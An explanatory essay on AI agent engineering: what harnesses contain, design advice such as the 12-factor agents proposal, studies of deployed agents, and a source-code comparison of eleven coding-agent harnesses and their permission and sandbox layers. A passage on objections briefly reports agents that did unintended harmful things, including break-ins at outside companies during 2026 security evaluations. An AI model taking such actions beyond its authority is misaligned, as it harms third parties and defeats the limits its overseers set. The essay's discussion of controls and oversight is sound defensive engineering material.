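# Are AI agents best understood as quickly assembled software applications?

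## What an AI agent is made of, and what it means to call one an application

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses steps toward a goal and ordinary code carries them out. Companies use agents to answer customers, search for information and write software. Because a developer can connect a model to a few existing functions with very little code, some engineers conclude that an agent is another application, one that is unusually quick to build but needs the same testing, integration and maintenance as any other. Others reply that letting a model choose the steps makes an agent a different kind of software, and that the methods engineers developed for applications are not enough for it.

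### The parts of an agent

The model takes in text and produces an output, sometimes an answer and sometimes a request to use a tool, meaning a function, program or outside service such as a database search or a payment system. *How tool use works*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." A bare model also has no memory between calls. It answers one prompt and stops, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains.

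The harness is everything in an agent except the model: the code that calls the model repeatedly, the tools, the memory, the permissions and the interfaces. Anthropic's glossary uses the term this way for its own coding product: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." Some writers call all or part of this the "scaffold", and researchers also use "harness" for the test rig that scores a system from outside. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) proposes that an agent harness must meet four conditions: it must run a loop, give the model tools, manage what the model sees, and include at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions.

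The prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model, including the developer's standing instructions. The context is all the text available to the model at a given step: the prompt, the conversation so far, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier actions. The context has a maximum length, and tool descriptions take up part of it. OpenAI's *Function calling*, another developer guide, suggests offering a model fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn.

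In the agent loop, the model proposes an action, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model then proposes the next action.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer of an online shop selects an order from a menu and types that the lamp arrived broken and she wants her money back. The shop's agent has two tools. One refunds the selected order, and the other passes the conversation to a member of staff. One turn of the loop, with the reply that closes it, runs like this:

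| Step | What happens | Code or model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness assembles the context: the shop's instructions and refund policy, the customer's message, a description of each tool. | Code |
| 2 | The model outputs a structured request for the refund tool. It could have requested the staff tool, or simply written a reply. | Model |
| 3 | The harness checks the request. Does the tool exist, may this customer use it, and does the sum exceed the limit for automatic refunds? | Code |
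| 4 | The harness adds the order number, which it knows from the menu, and calls the payment system. | Code |
| 5 | The harness appends the payment system's response to the context and calls the model again. | Code |
| 6 | The model writes a message confirming the refund and requests no further tool. | Model |
| 7 | The harness finds no tool request, ends the loop and sends the message. | Code |

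Five of the seven steps are code that any web developer would recognise, and developers can use that code to limit what the model decides. OpenAI advises them not to make the model fill in anything the program already has, giving the example of a refund function that takes no order number. Software engineer Will Larson's essay *What can agents actually do?* recommends a tool that refunds a particular purchase over one that refunds an amount, so that nobody can trick the agent into paying out too much. Larson also suggests requiring human approval for refunds above $100. In the software described in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the run pauses until a person approves or rejects the action.

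These measures limit step 2, but the shop still relies on the model to judge whether this complaint deserves a refund under its policy. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval among the decisions that suit an agent, because it involves exceptions and context that fixed rules handle badly. The model handled only two of the seven steps, but one of them determined whether the shop issued a refund, so counting steps understates the model's part.

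The shop could have built a workflow instead. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from 2024, defines workflows as systems in which code fixes the path in advance, and agents as systems in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. In a refund workflow, code would send every message to a model, which would sort it as a refund request, a technical problem or a general question. If it was a refund request, code would check the purchase date, pay or decline the refund, and then call the model to write the letter. The model performs two of the steps, but their order never changes. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters, and agents for tasks where nobody can predict how many steps will be needed.

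Larson uses a broader definition, counting any combination of language models and software as an agent. Under that definition, agents are software almost by definition, which leaves little to investigate. The question remains open under the narrower definition, which requires the model to choose at least some of the steps.

### What engineers normally rely on

Conventional software engineering starts from requirements that state what the program should do, for whom, and within what limits. It depends heavily on repeatable behaviour. If the same code gives the same result for the same input, a test that passed yesterday and fails today shows that something has changed. Engineers write tests that pair inputs with expected outputs, and rerun them after each change to look for regressions, where a change meant to be harmless or helpful makes the program worse. They keep every version of the code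 so that they can find which one introduced a fault and go back to the one before. They maintain the program for as long as people use it, repairing faults and adapting it when the systems around it change.

Most of this carries over easily to a harness. The refund limit check in step 3 is a few lines of code that an ordinary test can cover. Step 2 is harder because the shop can write down a refund policy but can't list every message a customer might send, or assume that the model will treat two similar messages alike. Version records also have to cover more than code, since editing one sentence of the refund policy changes the product even if the code stays the same. In their survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) note that the baseline for an agent can include prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies alongside the code.

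### Three claims in one

To call an agent a quickly assembled application is to make three claims, and evidence for one of them need not support the others:

- (a) Composition: an agent is mostly ordinary software.
- (b) Speed: a developer can assemble a working agent quickly.
- (c) Discipline: established engineering practice is what makes an agent reliable and maintainable.

The claim about composition, that an agent is mostly software, has the clearest support. Larson writes of agents that "they are software programs", and stresses that the model can only suggest a tool call, which the surrounding program then runs or rejects. Stephan Schwab, a software consultant, describes an agent as "a model inside a software loop" in Caimito Agile Life's *What an AI Agent Actually Is* (2026). Dex Horthy's 12-factor proposal, a set of design principles for agents, begins from a similar observation.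 The refund example also fits the claim, but an example with two tools proves little about products in use. Testing the claim on those would mean examining the code of real harnesses. The answer also depends on what "mostly" measures, because a harness may contain nearly all the code in an agent while the model accounts for most of what the agent can do.

Anthropic reports that agents can handle sophisticated tasks but that "their implementation is often straightforward", and that many common patterns take only a few lines of code. A complete weather agent in OpenAI's guide consists of a name, one sentence of instructions and one tool. Neither company offers a measurement of building time, and both want developers to build on their models. The claim that agents are quick to build is believable for a first working version, but it is much less informative about a version a business could leave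 running. Larson's customer-support agent needs rules for escalation, staff who at first read every conversation, performance reviews that begin hourly and later become weekly, and alerts for unusual patterns. By Larson's account, this means building an entire software pipeline and then learning to operate it, with an engineering team.

People disagree about how much engineering discipline agents need. Larson thinks agents multiply the quality of whatever software design they sit in, good or bad, and that a bug-triage agent will work "as long as you treat it as a software product". The 2026 essay *Why agents will eat the world* describes a progression from scripts to functions to applications. Most teams run their agents from a chat session with some instruction files and basic scheduling, which the essay likens to scripts shared among colleagues. It counts an agent as an application once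 it runs on a schedule, with defined tools, for people who did not build it. From then on, the essay argues, the agent needs source control, an owner and monitoring, and its release to users is "a false finish line". The essay's evidence is the writer's conversations with companies, most of which had deployed one or two agents for simple work.

LangChain, a company that makes tools for building and monitoring agents, argues in *Agent Engineering* that agents need a separate engineering discipline. It says traditional software development assumes that developers mostly know the inputs and can define the outputs, but developers of agents can do neither. A user may type "make it pop", which an agent can interpret in several ways. An agent can also be online 99.99% of the time and still make bad decisions throughout, so the usual measures of whether a system works miss the failure. LangChain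 advises developers to test reasonably, release, and learn from what happens in use. It names Clay, Vanta, LinkedIn and Cloudflare as companies that succeeded by abandoning traditional methods, but doesn't compare them with teams that kept those methods.

The two positions are closer than their slogans suggest. LangChain's cycle of building, testing, releasing, observing and refining includes regression tests, and *Why agents will eat the world* calls for data science as well as product engineering. Both treat release as the start of the work. LangChain mainly disputes how much a team can establish before release. If LangChain is right, teams can rely much less on conventional pre-release tests and need to rely more on evaluations. An evaluation is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that measures how well an agent performs, whereas a conventional test gives a pass or a fail.

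Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, goes further than LangChain. Its October 2026 session, *Agents Aren't Apps*, was based on the premise that agents "operate on fundamentally different principles" and that methods centred on applications fall short. The published abstract doesn't list those principles or give an argument for the position.

### What the research covers

The survey by Ge and colleagues treats the agent itself as the software under development, whatever field the agent works in. This starting point agrees with the view that agents are applications, since the survey defines an agent as a software system that needs continuing development and maintenance. The survey sorts 355 papers into five stages of the software lifecycle, and a paper can count toward more than one: testing and assurance (215 papers), architecture and design (127), implementation and integration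 (76), maintenance and evolution (49), and requirements (26). No paper covers all five stages.

So researchers have studied how to test an agent far more than how to decide what it should do or how to keep it working. There is even less evidence from sustained use. Of the 517 contributions that their authors evaluated directly, Ge and colleagues class 464 as bounded studies, such as laboratory benchmarks, controlled experiments and simulations. Another 14 are based on authentic engineering work. Only 23, about 4%, come from production use, observation over time or independent replication. Maintenance has the most of these, with nine contributions from seven studies, and requirements has none.

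These figures mean that claim (c) lacks the sort of support its advocates might expect to find. There are methods for every stage of the lifecycle, but few records of anyone applying them to an agent through months of use and change. The figures do not show that conventional practice fails, however. The field is young, with 326 of the 355 papers dating from 2025 or 2026, and the main analysis leaves out more than a thousand preprints and any work that companies don't publish. Individual products, experiments and incidents provide better evidence about applying these methods over time.

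### Four objections

Critics of the comparison raise four main objections:

1. Results vary between runs, so an agent that succeeds at a task once may fail at the same task the next time.
2. Causes of failure are hard to locate, because much of the logic lies inside the model, where no engineer can read it line by line.
3. Better models make harness code obsolete, because code that makes up for a weakness in one model has no purpose once the next model lacks it.
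4. Agents take actions nobody wrote, because the model can combine its tools in ways that no developer specified.

LangChain holds the first two. It calls agents non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can give different outputs, and tells engineers that "you can't debug the old way" and that they have to inspect each decision and tool call. Anthropic's Research product, which Ge and colleagues use as an example, shows the difficulty. Users complained that it missed easily found information, and the team could not tell whether poor search queries, a poor choice of sources or failing tools were the cause until it added a record of each run. Engineers have long kept such records of ordinary programs.

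*The bitter lesson for software*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a broad form of the third objection. It argues that the range of classical software worth building is shrinking, with infrastructure and other repeatable, easily measured components staying in code while agents take over higher-level tasks. The essay is about software in general, so applying it to harnesses takes a further step. If that step is sound, claim (a) would weaken over time, because the ordinary part of an agent would keep getting smaller. Maintenance would also change, because a team would spend part of its effort deleting code that still works.

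A reader commenting on *Why agents will eat the world* states the fourth objection well. The reader observes that traditional software mostly executes logic that someone explicitly wrote, whereas agents "operate with delegated authority", interpreting a situation and choosing among possible actions. Schwab accepts that agents have done unintended and harmful things, including break-ins at outside companies during security evaluations in 2026, but blames technical controls that failed to express or enforce the intended limits. If Schwab is right, the fourth objection is an argument for more conventional engineering. That engineering works only if developers can set limits without first foreseeing the agent's actions. A refund cap meets this condition because it blocks any larger refund, whatever the model outputs. It is less clear what the equivalent would be for an agent that can run any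 command on a computer.

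## The 12-factor agents proposal and what companies deploy

In April 2025 Dex Horthy published *12 Factor Agents*, a guide to building agents that customers can rely on. Horthy founded HumanLayer, whose first product let agents ask people for approval by email or Slack. He had tried the popular frameworks, code libraries that supply a ready-made loop and assemble the prompts, and had talked to many founders building products. He concluded that most of what companies sold as AI agents was "not all that agentic". Many products were mostly ordinary deterministic code that called a model at a few chosen points.

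Horthy's 2025 talk *12-Factor Agents* drew on conversations with more than 100 founders, builders and engineers. According to the conference's write-up, a framework could quickly get a project to 70–80% quality (a rule of thumb, not a test score). Progress then stalled because fixing the remaining failures meant finding out what the framework was doing. Horthy describes tracing through seven layers of function calls to learn how a prompt was assembled.

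He gave one of his own early agents a file of commands for building a piece of software, and it ran them in the wrong order. He spent two hours editing the prompt until it spelled out the exact sequence, which he could have written as an ordinary script in about 90 seconds. When the right order is already known, an agent may take longer to build than a script.

The guide's title refers to the twelve-factor app, a list of rules from the hosting company Heroku for making web applications easy to deploy, restart and scale. Like Heroku's list, Horthy's contains principles to apply in one's own code, not software to install. Several of the twelve factors, including contacting people through tool calls and pausing an agent until they answer, also describe what HumanLayer was selling.

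Under Anthropic's definitions, many of the products Horthy saw are workflows, because code fixes the order of their steps. They are evidence that companies often avoided agents, which is a weaker claim than saying that agents are mostly ordinary software. Horthy's own design does contain a small agent.

### How the design works

Programmers have long drawn programs as flow charts. According to Horthy, agents appealed to developers because they could supply a goal and some tools and let the model work out the steps instead. But every step adds text to the context, and a model with a long context tends to lose track of what it is doing and repeat an approach that has already failed. Most builders he had talked to gave up on letting the model run in a plain loop after finding that runs longer than 10 to 20 turns became too muddled for it to recover. Errors also accumulate over a long run, and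 Horthy thinks even a 90% success rate is far too low for customers, who would not accept a web application that crashed on one page load in ten.

He therefore keeps the flow chart in code and puts a small agent loop inside it wherever a task needs judgment or an understanding of language.

As in the refund example, the model only outputs a structured request. When asked for a $750 payment link for a customer named Terri, it produces a short record with a function name, the amount and the customer's identifier. Code can then run the request, hold it for review or respond in some other way.

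Horthy tells teams to "own" the prompt, the context and the control flow, by which he means keeping all three in code they can read and change:

- **Prompt.** Some frameworks accept a role, a goal and a personality, and write the actual prompt out of sight. Horthy writes the full text himself and tests it like other code.
- **Context.** He stores a list of events and writes a function that turns them into text for the model. That function can leave out sensitive data, or drop an error once the agent has got past it.
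- **Control flow.** The code treats each kind of request differently. A list of open issues goes straight back to the model, while a production deployment stops the loop until a person has approved it.

Stopping the loop is easy because the model keeps nothing between calls. Everything the agent needs is in the list of events, so the harness can save the list to a database and shut down. When an answer arrives, perhaps the next day, the harness loads the list, adds the answer and calls the model again.

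Each agent has 3 to 10 steps, perhaps 20 at most, so that its context stays short and engineers can test its one job.

The agent contacts people through the same machinery. The model can output a request for human input, with a question and a level of urgency, and the harness delivers it and records the reply as another event. Whether this is a safeguard depends on whether the model or the code triggers it. Horthy's sample prompt tells the model to request approval for sensitive deployments, but a model that overlooks the instruction will skip that step. Only code that automatically holds every deployment request for approval would count as a control under Macedo's definition of a harness.

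### A deployment assistant built both ways

HumanLayer used an agent of this kind to release its own software. For comparison, suppose a team builds the agent as a free-running loop. The team tells the model to put the latest version into production and gives it tools to list versions, run tests, and deploy the front end (the pages users see) and the back end (the server programs behind them). The model picks every step and stops when it judges the work complete.

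In Horthy's version, the process begins when a person accepts a code change. Code deploys the change to a test environment, runs the tests there, and then gives the agent an instruction naming the exact version to release. The agent requests a front-end deployment. Code holds the request and sends it to a person for approval, who replies, "can you deploy the backend first?" The model turns this into a request to deploy the back end, the person approves, and code carries it out. The front end follows in the same way. After the agent finishes, code runs the tests again, this time against production. Horthy says the model is mainly useful here for understanding the person's reply and proposing a new course.

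The two versions differ most when something goes wrong:

| What goes wrong | Free-running loop | Horthy's design |
|---|---|---|
| The model picks the wrong order | The front end goes live without the back end it needs | A person can reject the request before anything runs |
| The deployment service does not respond | The model reads the error and chooses what to do, which may mean repeating the same call indefinitely | The model may try again twice; after three failures in a row the harness stops the loop and can call in a person |
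| The program restarts while waiting | The record of the task disappears with the program's memory | The harness reloads the saved record and continues |
| The new version is faulty | The model may or may not run the tests | Code always runs the tests and can pass a failure to a separate agent that restores the old version |

Some of these protections do not require small agents. A developer could add an error limit and a saved record to the free-running loop and still let the model decide what to do next, and Horthy says teams can adopt his error handling on its own. The design also does not prevent the record from being wrong if the program crashes after deploying the back end but before saving the result. Engineers who build payment systems handle the same problem by making operations safe to repeat.

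### Evidence from deployed agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), published in December, provides a larger body of evidence on Horthy's observation. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams, 14 with an agent in production and six with a pilot serving real users. They also collected 306 survey responses from people building agents, and their main analysis used the 86 from people whose systems were in production or pilot. At least three researchers independently sorted each set of interview notes by theme. Every survey question was optional, so some percentages are based on only about 30 answers.

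The interviews support Horthy. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had defined the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's agent for insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model has freedom only within each task. Only one team let its agent explore without such a plan, and did so in an isolated environment with strict automated checks.

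Of the 60 survey respondents who answered, 68% said their agent executed at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. These step counts are close to the range Horthy recommends, but they measure how long an agent works without supervision, not how much of the product is ordinary code.

The evidence on frameworks is mixed. Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams had written their own harness, as the makers of the leading coding agents do, and two had started with a framework but abandoned it for production. They wanted flexibility and fewer dependencies, and some had security policies that ruled out certain libraries. But in the survey, 61% of respondents with deployed agents used a framework. Horthy's remark that he saw few frameworks in production may be true mainly of the kind of team he talked to.

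Companies also limit what agents can access and do. Some agents that investigate outages can read production systems but not change them. Other agents work through an interface that exposes only a few operations, or have the same access rights as the employee using them. About half of the surveyed systems mainly serve the company's own staff, who can catch mistakes before a customer sees them.

People do much of the evaluation too. Among 31 respondents, 74% relied on human checks, 52% used a model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of benchmark tasks with expected outputs, and depended on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. Quick tests are hard to devise for many tasks. The insurance team learns of a mistake through a financial loss or a delayed approval, while a coding agent can run the program's tests at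 once. Pan and colleagues regard the preference for simple, controllable methods as traditional engineering, but they consider the need to keep checking after release that the output is correct distinctive of agents.

The study is a limited test of Horthy's advice. The researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks, and they describe the results as qualitative evidence, not fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They also studied only systems that had reached users. Constrained agents that failed would not appear in the sample, so the study can't establish that the constraints made the others succeed.

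A year later, the pattern still held outside the technology industry. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, reviewed agents at banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers. At Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations for planning the electrical grid, but engineers check the results and make the decisions. At DBS Bank, 70 to 80 specialised agents work in a chain to help draft credit memos, and staff remain answerable for the final analysis. Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves, so these cases are better evidence of how companies arrange the work than of how well it goes.

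An engineer at the ride-hailing company Lyft warned Lorica that scripts can stop an agent from handling situations its developers did not foresee. Lyft sends sensitive cases involving fraud or safety to people, but doesn't prescribe every step the agent takes in other cases. A company can thus restrict an agent's authority without prescribing its steps. Horthy's deployment assistant is restricted in both ways. There is reason to restrict an agent's authority even when the model is capable.

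Lorica's examples also help distinguish building an agent from running one. At Grand Isle Shipyard, an operations executive with no IT background built about 20 agents for fleet safety and compliance. But at the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, by its own count, 88% of AI trial projects never came into wide use. Tottenham Hotspur spent about two years consolidating customer records and replacing fragmented systems before it launched an agent for fans. Much of the work of making an agent useful to a business can be in the systems around it.

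### Salesforce's move towards scripted steps

Salesforce sells customer-management software, including Agentforce, which businesses use to build agents for sales and service. In October 2025 it announced Agent Script, a language in which developers combine fixed logic with instructions to a model. Winkelmeyer (2025), in *Introducing Hybrid Reasoning with Agent Script*, gives order refunds and loan applications as examples of tasks that must follow strict, predictable steps. OpenAI had listed refund approval among the decisions that suit an agent. The two positions are compatible if the model judges whether a complaint has merit and code controls the steps around that judgment.

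Salesforce engineers gave practical reasons for the change. Mui, in *Agentforce's Agent Graph*, describes how a home builder's agent guiding a customer through an inquiry form can lose track of the form if the customer asks about the weather in Austin. Developers typically responded to such failures by adding instructions to the prompt, a cycle Mui calls "doom-prompting". In the new design, code records the agent's goal and its position in the process, and small agents handle separate tasks, much as Horthy had proposed. Shrivastava (2026), in *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals*, adds the security reason that a developer can instruct a model to verify a customer before sharing order details, but can't guarantee it will do so every time.

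The press took this as a loss of faith. Holmes and McLaughlin first reported the story in *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined*, and The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* reported that a marketing executive had cited the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions. Salesforce called this framing an oversimplification, according to Morgan, in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* But its own year-end statement, *In 2025, AI Grew Up* (2025), concedes that language models alone cannot get a product from demonstration to dependable use, and presents fixed logic as a step forward. Salesforce's documentation now recommends the builder based on Agent Script for all new agents. The company did move towards scripted steps, but it kept the model to converse with customers and interpret what they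 want. Salesforce has a commercial interest in this account, and Mui gives no before-and-after figures.

Salesforce's engineers reached a similar conclusion about an agent for internal use. FORSMILE's *SalesforceのインフラAIエージェント* (2026), a Japanese account of their June 2026 post, describes an agent meant to find computing capacity that services had reserved but did not use, and to propose changes to their settings, which were scattered across several systems. The engineers added an instruction for each exception until the prompt resembled software written in English, but it did not become more reliable. They then divided the work among several agents, but the same input still produced different plans on different runs, even with a better model. In the version that worked, one agent investigates the settings, a conventional mathematical solver calculates the best values, another agent writes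 the change, and automated checks verify it. Salesforce reported a large improvement in reliability but did not publish a figure.

Salesforce was scripting some procedures more tightly, but it was also letting agents run for much longer elsewhere. Rijo (2026), in *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats*, reports that Agentforce gained support in September 2026 for agents that work towards a goal over several weeks. Salesforce planned to keep one of them, a sales agent called Hunter, in a pilot until November.

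### Did better models overtake the argument?

Horthy's critics can reply that he was describing the models of early 2025. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex later succeeded using the pattern he advised against, in which a model has some tools and directs a loop. In February 2026, Willison's weblog (2026) included the remark that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Pan and colleagues finished collecting their data in November 2025, just before that change.

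By mid-2026 developers were adding further loops. *The Coming Loop* describes systems in which a coding agent attempts a task from a queue and a harness checks whether the task is finished or needs another session. One early version, Ralph, repeatedly feeds the same prompt to a fresh agent while the files on disk preserve the progress. If a model can finish a large job this way, a 20-step limit only hinders it.

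Horthy had partly anticipated this. In his guide, he predicts that agents will take over more of the flow chart as models improve, and he advises teams to expand an agent's scope only as fast as quality allows. In a December 2025 interview, Huber and Horthy's *Dex Horthy on Agents and Context Engineering*, he joked that teams had written code to help GPT-3.5 that they could throw away once GPT-4 arrived. But he expected small contexts to remain useful for as long as models use the current form of attention, the mechanism that relates each piece of text in the context to every other.

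His practical advice had changed by the time of *The Great Loops Debate* (Howe, Horthy and colleagues, 2026). He accepted unattended loops for mechanical work with a clear specification and good tests, but he rejected the idea that engineers could stop reading the code. He also set generous limits on context, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models process): about 100,000 for beginners and possibly 200,000 with the largest models, but under 60,000 for his hardest problems.

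In the Agentic AI Foundation's September 2026 profile *Dex Horthy*, Horthy said that better models had not changed his mind. He had tested several on part of SlopCodeBench, a benchmark that reveals new requirements in stages, so an agent has to extend its own earlier code. Of 30 checkpoints, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol each passed 10 under strict scoring, and two runs of the Chinese model Kimi K3 passed eight and seven. Every model accumulated defects as the work went on. HumanLayer had also let agents build a system under light supervision for three or four months, and eventually abandoned 30,000 to 40,000 lines of code.

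Horthy cautions that the benchmark sample was small, and HumanLayer's experience is a single case. Both also concern a different problem from the one in his guide. In 2025 he argued that a long-running agent gets lost before it finishes the job. By 2026 he was arguing that it finishes the job but leaves code that becomes increasingly hard to change. The 2025 argument largely no longer holds for coding because models have improved. It has weakened less for tasks such as insurance approvals, where no test suite can reveal the agent's mistakes within seconds.

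Some of the twelve factors have held up better than the step limit. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, writes that agents working over many sessions need to store state outside the context, as Horthy advised. Ian Livingstone, who defended loops in the loops debate, also argued that the infrastructure around the model has to enforce permissions because the model can't be relied on to do so. In Heavybit's *What's Missing to Make AI Agents Mainstream?*, Horthy said he was unsure whether his team would still be using its current coding techniques in six months, though he thought the 12-factor work had become more relevant as coding agents improved. In 2026 he gave a talk called *Why Software Factories Fail*, and that November HumanLayer joined Factory (2026), a maker of autonomous coding agents, to build what the company calls "the future of software factories".

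### Customising a few general agents

In *Agents are Systems Software*, Tim Kellogg accepts that a harness is serious software and concludes that most companies should not write one. He compares agents to web browsers and database engines. Companies once built their own, which were often unreliable. Today they use a few well-tested products and customise them with web pages or database queries.

Kellogg once built a general agent with its own isolated file system and the ability to delegate work to other agents. It worked, but Kellogg didn't want to own the code, because none of it was specific to the company's business. Kellogg thinks frameworks mostly leave out the difficult parts, which include handling errors from outside tools, asking users for permission, reusing earlier computation to save money, and security. Kellogg therefore recommends that a company that wants 500 agents take a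 general product such as Claude Code or Codex and adapt it with prompts, tools and scripts. Kellogg is still happy for people to write simple scripts that call a model.

If Kellogg is right, an agent is quick to assemble because another company has already done the slow part. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had not relied on another company in this way, often because they needed close links to their own data and systems. Lorica describes a middle option, in which a company builds access controls, monitoring and evaluation once and lets many teams create agents on top of them. About 400 employees of the insurance broker MRH Trowe gained access to such a platform in its first month.

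Horthy follows Kellogg's advice in some of his own work. In the December 2025 interview, he describes keeping HumanLayer's customer records in text files that Claude Code updates, with a weekly routine that checks his calendar for new contacts. That suits an internal tool whose mistakes he can correct himself. But a company that adapts Claude Code for its customers gives Anthropic control of the loop and much of the context, the parts Horthy tells teams to own.

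## Eleven coding agents compared: how much code an agent needs

A company that adapts Claude Code instead of writing its own harness saves some programming. How much depends on what such a harness contains. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses to find out.

The researchers chose the eleven agents for variety in design, maturity and market position. Four come from companies that also train models: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Mistral's Vibe. The other seven are open-source projects: OpenHands, Aider, mini-SWE-agent, Hermes, Pi, OpenCode and OpenClaw. Ten of the eleven edit code themselves. OpenClaw, included as a contrast, is a personal assistant that hands coding work to other agents.

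They studied each program as it stood in July 2026, except Claude Code. Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's source, so they used a copy that had circulated publicly since March, and the product on sale in July may have differed from it. Their study is good evidence of how engineers build harnesses, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the harnesses work, because they did not run the agents against each other.

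### The seven parts of a harness

Barbaste and colleagues divide a harness into seven subsystems. Each harness in the study reflects a design choice about every subsystem, even if the choice is to leave it out. The table shows the smallest and largest versions of each.

| Subsystem | What it does | Small form | Large form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Alternates between calling the model and carrying out its requests | mini-SWE-agent repeats one short cycle until the task ends | OpenHands saves every event to disk, can replay or branch a run, and can carry out several requests at once |
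| Connection to the model | Sends the prompt in the form a provider expects and reads the reply | mini-SWE-agent makes one call through a shared library | Hermes has five connections of its own and 29 provider profiles |
| Tools | Defines what the model can ask for | mini-SWE-agent offers only the command line | Claude Code has 43 tools and describes some of them only when the model searches for them |
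| Memory and context | Decides what the model sees and what carries over between sessions | mini-SWE-agent sends the whole history every time | Codex has a background agent that reads past sessions and files what may be useful later |
| Safety and permissions | Decides which actions run, which need approval and which never run | mini-SWE-agent limits cost and number of steps | Codex combines written rules, a model that reviews risky actions, and barriers in three operating systems |
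| Orchestration | Lets one agent start and direct others | Aider has none | Claude Code's agents can start agents that start further agents |
| Extensibility | Lets users add capabilities | mini-SWE-agent accepts any replacement part that has the right functions | Pi makes almost everything an add-on, and Codex has a marketplace for plugins |

No product has a large version of every subsystem, and a subsystem's size mostly reflects which problems its developers decided to worry about. Codex has no automatic check for an agent that keeps repeating itself. Pi has no built-in sandbox, a barrier that limits which files and network connections a program can reach. According to its documentation, a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code, but it also lacks its own operating-system sandbox and relies on outside software such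 as Docker for isolation. Its developers put their effort into detecting malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages.

### An agent in a dozen lines

mini-SWE-agent supplies the small form of six of the seven subsystems. It comes from researchers at Princeton and Stanford, who kept it minimal to see how much a capable model could do with very little around it. In outline, it works like this:

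```
messages = [instructions, task]

repeat:
    if the run has reached its limit on steps, cost or time:
        stop
    reply = ask_model(messages)
    add reply to messages
    for each command in reply:
        output = run_in_shell(command)
        add output to messages
    if the last message marks the end of the task:
        stop
```

Suppose a program crashes whenever a user enters 29 February. The list of messages starts with the standing instructions and the bug report. The model replies with a command that searches the project for code that handles dates. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the list and sends the longer list back to the model. The model then issues commands to open a file, change a line and run the project's tests. When the tests pass, it signals that it has finished, and the loop ends.

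The harness has no function for searching, reading or editing files because the command line already has programs for all three. The model must therefore be able to use those programs. Each command runs in a fresh shell, so changing folders in one command does not affect the next, and the model is instructed to specify the folder every time.

Barbaste and colleagues describe this harness as about 100 lines of Python. That figure covers only the core, and they put the project's whole source tree at roughly 5,000 lines. Even the larger figure leaves out the library that connects to model providers and the command-line programs that do the searching and editing. A harness can be this short partly because it can call so much ordinary software that other people have written.

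It fails Macedo's test for a harness because it is so short that it does nothing to manage what the model sees. Macedo calls such a system a "naive wrapper" and expects it to break down on long tasks.

The tiny mini-SWE-agent still did well on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent solves a problem if its change passes the project's tests. In spring 2026 the published scores were 77.6% for OpenHands, at least 74% for mini-SWE-agent, 72.7% for Claude Code and 69.1% for Codex. These scores are now out of date because stronger models have replaced the ones used. They also don't rank the agents fairly, because each developer chose its own model and settings and reported its own score. Barbaste and colleagues removed the scores from their comparison table for this reason, but still rely on them to conclude that a more sophisticated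 loop does not predict a better result. The scores show that a tiny harness was enough for many of these tasks, but not whether the same model would have done better or worse in a larger one.

### What a million lines add

In July 2026, Codex had about 1.1 million lines of Rust code, around 220 times the size of mini-SWE-agent's source tree.

If the model in mini-SWE-agent asks to delete a folder, the harness normally deletes it. A cautious user can turn on a confirmation step or run the agent inside a container, which keeps the damage away from the rest of the computer. Codex has four layers of protection for the same request:

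1. Written rules allow a command, forbid it or require approval. A rule can include examples of commands it should and should not match, and Codex checks those examples when it loads the rule.
2. Scripts supplied by the user can block the command.
3. If the command needs approval, a separate model session called Guardian can review it. Codex treats a late or garbled verdict as a refusal.
4. A sandbox limits what the command can touch if it does run. The project's version history stays read-only even inside a folder that the agent is allowed to change.

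The sandbox alone needs different code for Linux, macOS and Windows. Most of this is familiar security engineering, though Guardian is less familiar because it uses one model's judgment to check another's.

Other code helps an agent recover from faults. A model's reply can reach its length limit halfway through a request to write a file. The fragment may still look like a valid request, so a simple harness could save half a file and continue. Pi rejects every tool request in a reply that was cut off this way. Gemini CLI stops a run after five identical tool calls. OpenCode saves a snapshot of the project at each step so a user can undo the agent's work. Hermes can prevent the model from finishing if the model has changed code without producing new evidence that the code works.

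Interfaces also add a lot of code. Excluding tests, about three-fifths of OpenCode's source is its terminal, web and desktop programs and the libraries that let other software connect to it. Codex has more than 100,000 lines for connections to other programs, plugins and live voice.

Some code exists to save money. Providers can reuse their processing of a prompt's opening text when that text is identical from one call to the next, and they charge less for the reused part. Hermes puts the date in its prompt but not the time, because including the time would change the text between calls and prevent reuse. Pi calculates how many dollars each avoidable change to the opening text wasted. Mistral Vibe can cap the cost of a session.

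Barbaste and colleagues conclude that most of the code in the production harnesses serves purposes other than completing the task, mainly safety, ease of use and extensibility. They judged this by reading the code and, apart from a few cases such as OpenCode's interfaces, did not count the lines serving each purpose.

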